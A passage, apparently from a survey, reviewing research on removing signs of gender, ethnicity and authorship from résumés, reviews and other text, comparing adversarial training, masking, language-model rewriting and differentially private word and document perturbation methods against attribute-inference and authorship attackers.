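The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker of the same design on its output.

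| Main task | Attribute | New attacker, no adversarial training (%) | New attacker, after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweet | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

For gender, adversarial training removed less than a sixth of the attacker's advantage over guessing, although the adversary's own score suggested that no gender information was left. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy for race in the first task was higher still, at 59.7%. Using five adversaries lowered the figure on the original tweets from 56.0% to 54.8% but did not eliminate the leak. Elazar and Goldberg criticise earlier work that reported only the adversary's accuracy and advise always testing with a separately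 trained attacker.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared adversarial training with cleaning the text. They measured the ratio of the less common sex to the more common one in each model's top 100. Adversarial training on the original biographies gave ratios of 35% to 70%, depending on the language model, while cleaning the biographies without adversarial training gave 67% to 92%.

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, retrained their classifiers after masking predictive words. They used 8,992 letters recommending doctors for a US training programme in anaesthesiology, and tried to predict the applicant's gender. After they had changed all male terms to female ones, DistilBERT, a small language model, reached a macro F1 of 0.577. This measure gives equal weight to performance on men and women, and random guessing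 scores about 0.5. They then masked up to 60 predictive nouns, verbs and adjectives and retrained the model, which lowered its score to 0.550. The same step lowered the score of a second model, RoBERTa, only from 0.553 to 0.550. The test set had about 900 letters, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

The score of a third model, Llama 2, fell much more, from 0.561 to 0.408, but its retraining had most likely failed. Because 69% of the letters were about men, a classifier that always predicts "male" also scores 0.408. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of masking. The starting scores were also so low, and the masked words so few, that the experiment can't show what retraining would do after 10,000 deletions. Alexander and colleagues did not measure whether the masked letters were still useful, and they warn that human readers may have trouble understanding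 them.

### Neutral versions written by language models

A language model can replace gendered wording without leaving gaps in the text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tried this on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with a résumé, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation. Language models obscured names, pronouns, titles, family terms, gendered job titles and single-sex organisations, for example by changing "he" to "they". The researchers then trained new models on embeddings of the documents to predict each applicant's gender. The AUROC was 0.996 for the original applications and 0.813 for the neutral versions. The second figure measures an adaptive attacker, because the model was trained on the neutral versions. It had little training data, however, and an attacker with many more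 applications to learn from would probably do better.

Isley and colleagues also worked out how much bias a model inherits when it can detect gender. They took the admissions officers' scores, which range from 4 to 20, as the truth and distorted them by adding an average of b points for men and subtracting the same for women. They then changed the signs of gender in each application and compared a model's predictions for the male and female versions. If the model predicts the distorted scores as well as its input allows, the average difference between the two versions is

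bias = bias₀ + 2b · D.

Here bias₀ is the difference for a model trained on the true scores. D measures how much more likely the applicant is to be a man, given the model's input, when the signs are male instead of female. For the original applications D was 0.91, so at b = 2.5 the distortion added 2 × 2.5 × 0.91 = 4.55 points to the difference. Almost no women remained among the model's top-ranked 20% of applicants.

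D is necessarily zero for the neutral versions because the male and female versions of an application become the same text. An employer that audits its model by swapping names and pronouns would therefore find no bias. But the AUROC of 0.813 shows that the text still contains other signs of gender, and a model trained on biased scores can use them to give women lower scores.

The researchers got better results by replacing the text with scores. They drew up 396 criteria with the admissions staff, such as grades and work experience, and had a language model score every application on each one. Gender was much harder to predict from these scores (0.617), and models trained on them selected the best-qualified and most gender-balanced classes in the simulation. The comparison is biased towards this approach, because the criteria came from the same office as the scores treated as ground truth.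 The method also produces a table of scores instead of a rewritten application, so it doesn't help anyone who needs the text.

Language models can also add signs of gender to a text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues gave several models 30 anonymous job profiles, each paired with 40 names, and had them write German résumés. Only the name indicated gender. The researchers then removed the names, converted gendered nouns to a common form and trained a new classifier to predict gender from the resulting text. It achieved an AUROC of 0.900 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, all small models from 2024 and 2025.

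The classifier needed only a few words to infer gender. The models tended to call a woman a "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a skilled worker. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann", which the cleaning rules turned into "Fach-mann/-frau". The rules merged the male and female forms but kept both distinct from the neutral one. Mapping all three to a single word would remove this particular clue. Leininger and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution to applicants, which is not to tell the model their name.

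### Whether the remaining signs change decisions

An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model, without training it on past decisions, may still get biased results. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one sex and one of four ethnic groups to otherwise identical résumés for jobs in Singapore. The models they tested inferred gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980. For one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, hobbies alone raised the score from 0.861 to 0.980. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Parasurama and Sedoc's finding that deleting hobbies made no difference. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical hobbies, such as building PCs for men and baking for women, and the only other signs of gender in their résumés were the added activities and volunteering, whereas real résumés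 have many more signs that can substitute for hobbies.

When 18 models scored the résumés one by one, résumés with male associations ranked higher in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. But when the models compared résumés directly, men ranked higher only in the Chinese and Caucasian groups.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found a much smaller effect in a similar experiment on ethnic background, using Australian jobs and nine open-weight models. The models identified the intended group in 75.7% of cases, even though every résumé listed the same language. Yet the average scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. In direct comparisons, a model that had to choose a winner appeared to discriminate heavily, but when ties were allowed, most models declared one at least 94% of the time. The choice of measure may explain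 part of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group got the highest score for a job, so a one-point difference could decide the outcome even though it would barely change an average.

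## Replacing words at random under a privacy guarantee

Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the résumé words that one classifier relied on, so another classifier could still use the rest. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, and several groups have tried to apply it to text by replacing each word at random. Many build on a method from Amazon that Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) presented in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*. They designed it for companies that want to give analysts their users' text in readable form.

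### From word to vector and back

The method treats the numbers in a word embedding as coordinates. GloVe, a common choice, gives each of 400,000 words between 50 and 300 of them. For each word in a text, the program

1. looks up the word's coordinates;
2. draws a random direction and a random distance, which averages n/ε when each word has n coordinates;
3. moves that far from the original word in that direction;
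4. outputs the word that lies nearest to the point it has reached.

A small privacy budget ε therefore means long moves. With 300 coordinates, the average distance is 300 at ε = 1 and 30 at ε = 10. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* includes a film review whose author "fell asleep 10 minutes from the end, really, really bored". The researchers first removed numbers and common words, then applied the method:

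| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | case | fell | asleep | minute | end | really | really | bored |
| ε = 1 | sniper | breakfast | meh | substantive | paternal | verifiably | viking | flute |
| ε = 10 | case | export | asleep | minute | dillon | unable | lot | bored |

At ε = 1, none of the passage remains. At ε = 10, half of the words are unchanged, and a reader can still tell that somebody was bored and asleep.

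### Metric privacy

Under the strict, local version of differential privacy, any two words must produce a given output with similar probability, however different their meanings. Feyisetan and colleagues considered this impractical. In a large vocabulary, the few words related to the original would almost never come up. They turned instead to metric privacy, a looser condition that other researchers had developed for location data. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any inputs x and x′ and any output y,

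Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y].

The only new element is d(x, x′), the distance between the inputs. For two texts of equal length, it is the sum of the distances between the words in each position. Suppose two similar words lie 0.5 apart and two unrelated words lie 5 apart. At ε = 1, an output can be at most 1.6 times as likely under one of the similar words as under the other. For the unrelated words, the limit is 148 times. At ε = 10, the limits are 148 and about 5 × 10²¹.

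The guarantee holds because the probability of reaching a particular point falls exponentially with its distance from the original word, at a rate set by ε. Starting from a different word changes that distance by at most the distance between the two words, so it changes the probability by at most the factor in the definition. Choosing the nearest word reveals nothing more, because the choice depends only on the point reached.

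Metric privacy thus hides which of several similar words an author used, but reveals roughly what the author was writing about. This is often acceptable for locations, because a phone user may not mind disclosing the city as long as the street stays hidden. It protects less well against attribute inference. If the method replaced "Glendale" with "Phoenix", an attacker would infer the wrong town but still learn the state. If it replaced words in a midwife's post with near synonyms, the post would still be about childbirth, which could reveal the author's occupation.

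### Why synonyms are rare

In practice, the method seldom replaces a word with a near synonym. *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 5,000 random words at many values of ε. The method nearly always returned either the original word or a distant one, and rarely any of the original's 100 nearest neighbours.

They trace this to the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. The original word stays unless the random move takes the point more than halfway towards another word. A random move in 300 dimensions spreads over all of them, so only a small part of it, typically about √n/ε, points towards any particular neighbour. For a move of length 30, that part is about 1.7, which is usually less than half the distance to even the nearest neighbour, so the word doesn't change. When the noise is large enough to change it, a great many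 other words are hardly further away than the nearest one, and any of them may be the output.

Asghar and colleagues compare this with adding noise to the locations of Americans and reporting the nearest state. A Kansas resident easily ends up in a neighbouring state, but a Hawaii resident usually lands in the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. Almost every word in a high-dimensional vocabulary is similarly isolated, so the nearest word after adding noise is usually the original.

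Replacing words at random can leave personal details exposed and still distort the meaning. Asghar and colleagues altered a made-up note about Maria Gonzalez, a patient diagnosed with depression, at ε = 10 with 100 coordinates per word. The output changed her surname and street name but kept her first name, her house number and the fact that she was a clinic patient. It also replaced "depression" with "evanston". When the researchers asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it produced the fluent but false statement that the patient "was diagnosed in Evanston".

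### The original tests

Feyisetan and colleagues chose ε by running the method 1,000 times on each word and counting the results. At ε = 5, with 50 coordinates, every word produced at least 300 different outputs, and no word stayed unchanged more than 500 times. These counts show how uncertain an attacker would be about a single word on its own, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker could infer by combining evidence from a whole text.

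To measure utility, the group trained neural networks on three tasks: classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, classifying e-mails from the energy company Enron, and answering questions about insurance. They reported a loss of less than 2% when they trained the review classifier on altered text and tested it on unaltered text. The losses were larger on the other two tasks, and largest on question answering.

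Random errors do less harm in the film-review task because it has only two possible answers and the errors partly cancel out over 15,000 training reviews. The group also used budgets as high as 52 and claimed the small loss only for "a range" of budgets. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* altered both the training and the test reviews, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 75.0% at ε = 10 and to 56.8% at ε = 5, compared with 50% for guessing.

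Feyisetan and colleagues tested privacy with an attack meant to detect whether a model's training data included a given user's search queries. Two older ways of scrambling queries offered no protection against the attack, which had an AUROC of 1.0. With word-level noise, its AUROC was 0.98 at ε = 52, 0.61 at ε = 29, and between 0.04 and 0.36 at ε ≤ 23. The group described these lowest scores as better than chance, but an attacker could turn an AUROC of 0.04 into 0.96 by reversing the ranking.

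### The case against word-level noise

Mattern and colleagues raised both mathematical and linguistic objections. The first is that the method preserves the length of a text, so a ten-word output has probability 1 for a ten-word text and 0 for a twelve-word text. No finite ε can satisfy the definition of differential privacy for these two texts. Designers avoid the problem by limiting the guarantee to texts of equal length, but the output still reveals how long the original was.

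Their second objection is that the budgets for individual words add up. If each word has a budget of ε under the ordinary definition, the probabilities multiply, and the bound for a text of n words is e^(nε). For 100 words at ε = 10, the bound is e^1000, a 435-digit number that is meaningless as a limit. Even at ε = 0.1 per word, where this method produces gibberish, the bound for 100 words is e^10, or about 22,000.

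According to Mattern and colleagues, this growth remains under metric privacy but is hidden in the distance. They compare one author who writes "Today I feel great" with another who writes "I feel great today". Their styles differ only in the position of "today". If both add "and will get a coffee" after "great", the stylistic difference stays the same, but the texts now differ in nine positions instead of four. Suppose each mismatch adds 5 to the distance. At ε = 1, the bound then rises from e^20 to e^45, although ε has not changed.

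The linguistic objections arise because the method replaces each word separately. It cannot reorder a sentence, split it or join it to another, so the rewritten text keeps an author's habit of writing long sentences with many subordinate clauses. Mattern and colleagues cite earlier research that identified authors from sentence structure alone, and doubt that any method limited to swapping words can hide an author's identity.

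Replacing each word separately also breaks the grammar, because the program can put an adjective where a noun belongs. Mattern and colleagues applied the Amazon method to 1,000 words and looked up each original and its replacement in WordNet, a dictionary database that labels words as nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The word class changed in 17.3% of cases at ε = 8 and in 7.8% at ε = 10. They counted a change only if the two words had no class in common, and did not count other errors, such as a wrong tense.

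### Attacks on film and business reviews

These objections would matter less if the method worked against real attackers. Mattern and colleagues used it at ε = 10 for the film reviews on which their adaptive attacker scored 0.90. They also tested other privacy budgets and a second site. Their data were 10,000 film reviews from IMDb and 15,729 business reviews from Yelp, written by the ten most prolific reviewers on each site. All their classifiers were versions of BERT, and the sentiment classifier, like the adaptive attacker, was trained on altered reviews. As before, guessing scores 0.

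| Site and budget per word | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| IMDb, ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| IMDb, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| IMDb, ε = 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| IMDb, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Yelp, original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Yelp, ε = 12 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Yelp, ε = 10 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
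| Yelp, ε = 8 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Yelp, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The noise reduces the adaptive attacker's success, especially on Yelp, but it damages the opinions more. The relative gain is negative in all eight cases, from −0.28 to −0.01, but positive in all eight when both classifiers are trained only on original reviews.

The attacker had favourable conditions, with about a thousand or more reviews per author and only ten candidates. Someone with a handful of posts would be harder to identify. The experiment measured how well the attacker could recognise authors, not how well it could infer attributes such as age.

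Mattern and colleagues ran the same test on a second Amazon method. Feyisetan, Diethe and Drake (2019), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Representations for Preserving Privacy and Utility in Text*, had placed words in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that represents hierarchies well, so that the noise might turn "London" into "England". On a set of 3,001 Enron e-mails, an older attribution program made 147 correct guesses before the noise was added and 36 afterwards at ε = 0.5. But that program was a static attacker, and Mattern and colleagues point out that it only counted sequences of four characters.

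On the IMDb reviews, Mattern and colleagues' adaptive attacker scored 0.97 to 0.98 against the hyperbolic method, largely because the method left words outside its small vocabulary unchanged. When they deleted those words instead, the score fell to between 0.67 and 0.69. It was almost the same at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 8, which suggests that most of this protection came from the deletions rather than the noise. They wrote both programs themselves because no code was available, so details may differ from the originals.

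### The defence, and better noise

Feyisetan and colleagues had already conceded part of the mathematical criticism. They chose metric privacy because it is weaker than the local definition, and wrote that their paper "makes no claim" to guarantees in the classical sense. They also warned that ε means different things in different embeddings, and limited their formal protection to a setting in which each user submits a single word. The bound of e^1000 is therefore consistent with what they claimed. But a review contains many words by the same person, and these caveats do not protect the reviewer against an adaptive attacker.

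Other researchers have tried to improve the choice of replacements. The Mahalanobis mechanism stretches the noise in some directions so that isolated words are more likely to be replaced, and the Vickrey mechanism sometimes outputs the second-nearest word instead of the nearest. The truncated Gumbel mechanism chooses from a limited set of candidates, while the truncated exponential mechanism (TEM) selects a replacement directly, with closer words more likely. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* compared them on film reviews, representing each word with 300 coordinates. A sentiment classifier labelled 84.5% of the original reviews correctly.

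| Sentiment accuracy (%) | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Amazon method | 50.9 | 56.8 | 75.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 52.0 | 54.1 | 67.9 |
| Vickrey | 53.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 |
| Truncated Gumbel | 81.6 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| TEM | 50.3 | 81.9 | 83.2 |

The benchmark did not include an attacker, so the apparently large improvement from truncated Gumbel and TEM does not show how well they protect privacy. In its sample review, TEM returned all 20 words unchanged at both ε = 5 and ε = 10, which preserved the opinion but gave the writer no protection. The Gumbel mechanism changed most of the words at ε = 1, turning "bored" into "tired" and "sorry" into "embarrassed". It also turned "asleep" into "awake", since opposites occur in similar contexts and so lie close together. It had few alternatives for each word, which may make the original easier to guess.

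Asghar and colleagues did not change the noise, but added a step after the search for the nearest word to make close neighbours more common in the output. They report better utility. Because the step only processes the method's output, it neither weakens nor strengthens the formal guarantee.

### Replacing phrases instead of words

Meisenbacher and colleagues addressed the problems of grammar and length by replacing collocations, groups of words that often occur together. They collected millions of two- and three-word groups from web text and trained an embedding that gives coordinates to these groups as well as to single words. Their program divides "I think, therefore I am" into four units, "I think", the comma, "therefore I" and "am", instead of six. A total budget of 10 then allows 2.5 per unit instead of 1.67, so each unit needs less noise. A single word can also become a phrase, or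 the reverse, so the output can differ in length from the original.

They tried this on a news sentence that begins "this deal makes sense for both companies". At a base budget of 10, word-level noise turned these words into "savings hovers occasions dough photographing housemate restrictions". The collocation method produced "any deal that makes sense for both entities", but it kept the surname of the person quoted in the sentence. At this budget, similarity to the original averaged 0.74 with collocations and 0.18 with single words across four language tasks.

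These comparisons overstate the improvement. The two methods used different embeddings, so equal budgets need not mean equal noise. It is fairer to compare settings at which an adaptive attacker does about equally well. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested attackers who tried to name the author of Yelp reviews and to infer the reviewer's gender on Trustpilot, another review site:

| Reviews | Method and base budget | Adaptive attacker (F1) | Sentiment (F1) |
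|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, author | Original text | 90.6 | 81.8 |
| Yelp, author | Single words, ε = 50 | 59.2 | 48.1 |
| Yelp, author | Collocations, ε = 10 | 60.9 | 55.2 |
| Trustpilot, gender | Original text | 68.7 | 98.5 |
| Trustpilot, gender | Single words, ε = 50 | 60.5 | 68.6 |
| Trustpilot, gender | Collocations, ε = 5 | 61.3 | 83.4 |

On Trustpilot, replacing collocations preserves much more of the opinion and hides gender about equally well, although the attacker had only a small advantage over guessing to begin with. On Yelp, both methods remove nearly all of the sentiment before they hide the author. The score of 48.1 is what guessing would achieve, and the 55.2 for collocations varied by ten points between training runs.

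The best result on Yelp came from a version that gave each collocation no more budget than a single word. At a base budget of 25, the sentiment score was 76.5 and the attacker's score was 71.6, so the text kept 94% of its utility and the attacker kept 79% of its success. But the budget still adds up over the units. An average Yelp review has 187 words, so a budget of 25 per word totals about 4,700. This version uses somewhat less because it has fewer units to replace, but its total is still far too large for the formal bound to limit what an attacker can learn.

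## Rewriting whole documents under a privacy guarantee

Adding noise to one word at a time breaks the grammar and leaves the sentences in their original order. A language model can avoid both problems by paraphrasing the whole text. Mattern and colleagues suggested this in 2022 and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write paraphrases. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduced DP-Prompt, which skips the special training and prompts a general-purpose model for a paraphrase. Its formal guarantee comes from the randomness with which the model chooses each word.

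### How temperature sets the privacy budget

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. DP-Prompt puts the author's text into the prompt, followed by a request such as "Paraphrase of the document:". For each new token, the program then

1. has the model score every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the paraphrase so far;
2. clips the scores, raising any below b₁ to b₁ and lowering any above b₂ to b₂;
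3. turns the scores into probabilities;
4. draws a token at random and adds it to the paraphrase.

If token j has score u_j, its probability is

p_j = exp(u_j/T) / Σ exp(u_i/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score. At a high temperature, it often picks others.

Clipping limits how far a different original text could have moved any score. Suppose the original is either D, which gives scores u, or D′, which gives scores u′. For any token k,

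Pr[k | D] / Pr[k | D′] = exp((u_k − u′_k)/T) · Σ exp(u′_i/T) / Σ exp(u_i/T).

Let R = b₂ − b₁ be the range of the clipped scores. No score can differ by more than R between the two originals, so exp((u_k − u′_k)/T) is at most exp(R/T). The ratio of the sums is also at most exp(R/T), because each term on top is at most that many times the matching term below. The whole expression is therefore at most exp(2R/T), which gives

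ε per token = 2R/T.

The model uses the original text to generate each token, so the per-token privacy budgets add up to 2nR/T for a paraphrase of n tokens.

In *With Privacy, Size Matters*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) sampled the scores of FLAN-T5, an open Google model, and clipped them to between −95 and 8. The range is 103, so a temperature of 1.5 gives ε = (2 × 103)/1.5, or about 137 per token. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) lists budgets of 137 and 206 for DP-Prompt, which match temperatures of 1.5 and 1.0. At 137 per token, a 100-word text with one token per word has a total budget of about 13,700.

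A higher temperature lowers the budget, but too high a temperature makes the text unreadable. FLAN-T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. For its preferred token to have even a 50% chance when all the others have the lowest score, exp(R/T) must be about 32,000. That requires a budget of 2 × ln 32,000, or about 21 per token and 2,100 for 100 tokens. A total budget of 10 for the same 100 tokens would require a temperature of 2,060. The best token would then be at most 5% more likely than the worst, so the output would be random words.

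### DP-Prompt on film and business reviews

Utpala and colleagues tested DP-Prompt on 15,000 film reviews from IMDb and 17,336 business reviews from Yelp, with ten authors from each site. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the paraphrases at a temperature of 1.5. The attackers were versions of BERT used to identify the author of each review. Guessing would score about 0.1. The scores for the paraphrases below are calculated from the percentage reductions the group reports.

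| Reviews | Original text | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

A sentiment classifier did as well on the paraphrases as on the originals. The relative gain against the adaptive attacker is therefore about 0.10 on IMDb and 0.24 on Yelp, whereas word-level noise produced losses on both. But the adaptive attacker still recognised most of the authors.

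The paraphrases also keep much of the original content. ChatGPT reworded every sentence of one restaurant review but kept the $8 cocktail, the $3.25 club soda, the seared tuna with portabello "fries" and the lack of phone reception. Utpala and colleagues warn that the method can fail to remove explicit information such as postcodes, bank details or gender. They tested whether it hid the author's identity but did not test attribute inference.

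The formal guarantee in this experiment is almost meaningless. OpenAI does not reveal ChatGPT's scores, so the group could not clip them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because computers store numbers with limited precision, which keeps every score finite. They ran the open models in their study with 16-bit numbers, for which the largest possible score is 65,504. At a temperature of 1.5, that limit gives a privacy budget of about 175,000 per token. They also concede that sending private text to OpenAI defeats the purpose of local privacy, which is to avoid trusting anyone else with the original.

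They therefore repeated the test with open models that a user could run at home. The results below are for FLAN-T5 on the IMDb reviews with clipped scores. The attacker worked from embeddings of the reviews, which made it slightly weaker (0.93 on the original reviews).

| Temperature | Sentiment | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
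| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 1.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

FLAN-T5 hid the writers' identities much better than ChatGPT, but at a temperature of 1.5 it also lost nearly all of the opinion in the text, with a sentiment score close to the 0.5 or so expected from guessing. ChatGPT kept all of the opinion at that temperature, probably because its best tokens scored much higher than the rest. But at a temperature of 2 ChatGPT became incoherent too, writing of a garage that "my oil change was nowhere caplow and overall tidy professionalism".

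### Adding noise to a whole text at once, or to words in context

*DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2023) introduces DP-BART, a system that applies a single privacy budget to the whole document. It builds on BART, a model in which an encoder turns a text into a long list of numbers and a decoder turns the list back into text. DP-BART clips each number to between −C and C and adds random noise. The decoder then writes a text from the result. Ideally, a request to fly from Denver to Los Angeles on Thursday would become "Show me flights to cities in California this week", which would still be useful for training a travel assistant.

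The noise has to be large because the list is long. BART's smaller version uses 768 numbers per token, so a 20-token request becomes n = 15,360 numbers. Two lists can be up to 2C√n apart, and the noise has to be large enough to mask a difference of that size. With C = 0.1 and a budget of 500, the noise in each number is typically about 0.8 or more, although clipping keeps the numbers themselves between −0.1 and 0.1. Igamberdiev and Habernal reduce the noise by setting about three quarters of the numbers to zero, the same ones for every text, and retraining the model on public data to work without them. This halves the maximum distance and therefore the noise.

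*DP-MLM* (2024) goes back to replacing tokens one at a time, but with a model that uses context. The model receives the original text and a copy with one token hidden, then samples a replacement using clipped scores and a temperature, as in DP-Prompt. Replacing tokens one at a time keeps the sentence structure, which may help an attacker recognise the author.

Arnold (2025), in *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text*, applied several methods to a news sentence about a man named Amrozi, who accused his brother of "deliberately distorting his evidence". At ε = 100 per token, DP-MLM changed the brother to a nephew accused of "specifically distracting his testimony". DP-Prompt, running on Meta's Llama 3, produced text about a witness whose pregnant wife had left him. Arnold suggests that errors accumulate when a model writes from left to right, because each odd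 word influences the ones that follow, whereas DP-MLM still uses the original words on both sides of the word it is replacing. The evidence is indirect, because Arnold measured the geometry of the texts' embeddings and did not trace individual errors.

### Calibrating the budget by attack

A privacy budget of 1,000 covers the whole document in DP-BART but only one token in DP-Prompt or DP-MLM, where a 20-token sentence would use 20,000. Even when two methods apply the budget to the same unit, the proof for one may overestimate the leakage more than the proof for the other. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes comparing methods by how often an attacker can tell which text a rewrite came from.

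Their attacker sees a rewritten text and two candidates, the true original and a decoy from the same dataset. In one version of the attack, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, picks the likelier source. In the other, a program computes embeddings of all three texts and picks the candidate closest to the rewrite. The researchers mostly chose decoys that were unlike the original, which makes the attacker's task easier. After 10,000 trials, they take a cautious lower estimate p of the attacker's success rate and convert it to an empirical budget. With two candidates, this amounts to

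ε_emp = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A success rate of 50% or less gives 0. A rate of 75% gives ln 3, or about 1.1, the same as the coin-flip survey. The highest value that 10,000 trials can establish is about 7.5.

The group tested six methods on flight enquiries, voice commands, film-review sentences and Trustpilot reviews. DP-BART and ADePT, an older method that also adds noise to an encoded text, had empirical budgets close to zero even at nominal budgets of 1,000 or more. DP-Prompt and DP-MLM had much higher empirical budgets, which rose with the nominal budget. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers converted the token budgets for flight enquiries into sentence budgets, so the difference in units does not explain all of the gap between the methods.

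One of their examples is a review whose author asks the site not to share their name or e-mail address. At a nominal budget of 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the review unchanged except for capitalization. DP-MLM changed "used" to "considered" and "helped" to "acted", and DP-BART wrote "Click here to view the latest edition". At a budget of 10, DP-BART returned nothing, and DP-Prompt's output ended in "Elizabeth unlikelyfekt Vienna". Random tokens are expected at 10 per token, because the highest-scoring token has a probability of at most about 0.5%, even if all the others have the lowest score.

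The two attacks detect different clues. For example, DP-MLM turned a request for flights from Indianapolis to Seattle, Washington into "moving from india to salt washing". The language-model attack matched this to its source by their surface resemblance, while the embedding attack chose the decoy.

DP-BART's low scores come partly from its failure to write relevant text. The researchers could match the encoded text before and after noise was added more reliably as the budget grew, and almost perfectly at the largest budget, but the decoder did not turn the noisy encoding back into anything like the original. At a budget of 2,500, the decoder produced memorised phrases, so DP-BART's empirical budget was lower than at 1,000. Differential privacy ensures that decoding cannot weaken the guarantee, but does not measure how much decoding improves privacy.

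An empirical budget is a lower estimate of the leakage, whereas ε is an upper limit. Both attackers were static, meaning that they had not trained on rewritten texts. Training an attacker on each method's output could raise the figures and perhaps change the ranking of the methods.

### Larger datasets

Noise usually matters less in large datasets because random errors partly cancel out. Meisenbacher and Matthes tested this with a word-level method, DP-Prompt and DP-BART, each at three budgets. They rewrote news articles, pairs of sentences and reviews, then trained new classifiers on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each dataset. These are the results for DP-BART at a budget of 1,500 on 22,043 Yelp reviews by 50 authors:

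| Share of the reviews | Attacker, originals (%) | Adaptive attacker, rewrites (%) | Sentiment, originals (%) | Sentiment, rewrites (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 | 7.7 | 97.4 | 91.6 | −0.74 |
| 25% | 22.5 | 6.3 | 97.5 | 93.1 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 45.6 | 12.6 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 43.7 | 13.7 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 63.5 | 21.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 0.29 |

Meisenbacher and Matthes subtracted the guessing rate from the sentiment scores, which matters because about nine in ten of these reviews are favourable. They conclude that larger datasets generally offer a better balance. In a regression over all their runs, a dataset ten times as large was associated with a relative gain about 0.3 higher.

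The larger dataset is more dangerous for the reviewers, however. The attacker's success on the rewritten reviews almost triples, from 7.7% to 21.9%. Relative gain still improves, but more than half of the improvement comes about because the attacker's success on the original reviews rises even faster. The rest is a real benefit to the data holder, whose sentiment classifier learns more from the same noisy text.

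The study also tested one attribute, the reviewer's gender, on 366,210 Trustpilot reviews. An adaptive attacker identified gender correctly 75.2% of the time on the originals and about 70% of the time after DP-Prompt. DP-BART at its smallest budget lowered this to 60.1%, which is probably close to guessing. But at that budget, the sentiment classifier did worse than one that labels every review favourable.

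The budgets reported for DP-Prompt in this study, 1.14 to 1.6 per token, are hard to believe. Meisenbacher and Matthes say they rescaled the clipped scores to between 0 and 1, which would make R equal to 1. At a temperature of 1.5, the best token would then be only about twice as likely as the worst, and the output would be random. But classifiers trained on the rewritten news articles still identified the subject about 92% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the originals. The model almost certainly used the original range of scores, which gives budgets of about 118 to 165. Only the results on another dataset, of a million tweets, are consistent with random output. The sentiment score on those tweets fell to about 50%, which is the share of the most common label, and the attacker identified the correct author one time in a thousand, the same rate as guessing.

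### Dividing a fixed budget within a text

A total budget can protect some parts of a text more than others. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* tests 180 combinations of five ways to split a text into phrases, six ways to divide the budget among them, three total budgets and two sets of reviews. The noise comes from the original Amazon method, applied to phrases as well as words, so the output is not a fluent paraphrase. On Yelp reviews by ten authors, an even division and one based on YAKE, a program that finds keywords, gave these averages over the five ways of splitting:

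| Total budget | Division | Static attacker (F1) | Adaptive attacker (F1) | Sentiment (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | – | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.8 |
| 18.7 | Even | 14.6 | 77.5 | 48.1 |
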